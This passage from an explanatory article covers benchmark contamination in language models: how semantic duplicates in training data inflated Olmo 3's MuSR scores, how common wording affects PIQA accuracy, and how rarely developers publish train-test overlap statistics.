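| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–39% | 28–37% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points on items it had never seen in any form. Its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed about the same, so it seems to have learned something specific to MuSR. The usual check for overlap, which compares scores on seen and novel items, would have missed this inflation because the two scores were almost equal.

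Part of the gain may come from the training answers, which contained reasoning by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Olmo 3 could have learned from that reasoning how to approach this type of mystery. Results also differed on the other benchmarks, where reworded logic puzzles did not help reliably and exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mainly on those same tasks.

In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic share of duplicates. They had estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts were duplicates of any given MBPP task, so they made four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items and mixed these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000. The model scored 66.4% on the 125 items and 54.4% on the others, while a model trained on clean data scored 50.0% overall. The gain on the 125 items is probably not due to chance, but with so few items, the 4.4-point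 difference on the others could easily be. A second model, Qwen3, also improved on the items with duplicates but not on the others.

This amount of duplication is realistic for simple programming exercises, which are common on the internet, but much too high for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data. The experiment therefore shows how much a few hundred reworded items can inflate a score, but the actual inflation on any benchmark depends on how many such texts exist.

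A model can have an advantage on a test item whose wording was common in its training data. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, counted how often seven-token sequences from test items occurred in the pretraining data of four small open models. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy was up to 20 points higher on items with more common sequences. Replacing nouns and verbs with WordNet synonyms lowered accuracy on PIQA and two other tests of understanding by 16% to 27.5% relative to the original score, and on tests of grammar by 7% to 16%.

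Some of this drop may be unrelated to exposure, because dictionary synonyms often fit a sentence badly. A language model rated about 95% of sampled items as keeping their meaning, but awkward or rare words can still make a sentence harder for anyone. Ruzzetti and colleagues also measured whether the models could reproduce the test items word for word. This did not predict which items the models got right, so a search for memorised text would have missed the effect.

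### What developers publish

Benchmark designers can't measure these kinds of exposure unless they know what a model's training data contain. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 30 language models and found that developers had provided information on the overlap between training data and test sets for only nine. Four had openly licensed training data, which anyone can search, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and explained their method. By contacting developers, the researchers obtained new information about three more models. They argue that developers should publish overlap statistics, the training data or both whenever they report results on a public test set.

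A single percentage would not be enough, for the same reasons as with overlap inside a benchmark. A search for matching word sequences could find almost no overlap for MBPP, even though every MBPP task has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's data. For WiC, a useful figure would have to count WordNet entries as well as copies of the test file. Developers would need to state the measure and threshold they used, and report the score with and without the flagged items. That comparison can still miss inflation if training on some items also raises scores on the rest, as it does on MuSR.

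Publishing training data can also hurt a developer's reputation. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the copied logic puzzles only because Olmo 3's training data were public, and they warn readers not to conclude that the model is unusually contaminated. Developers who expect readers to draw that conclusion have a reason to keep their data closed.
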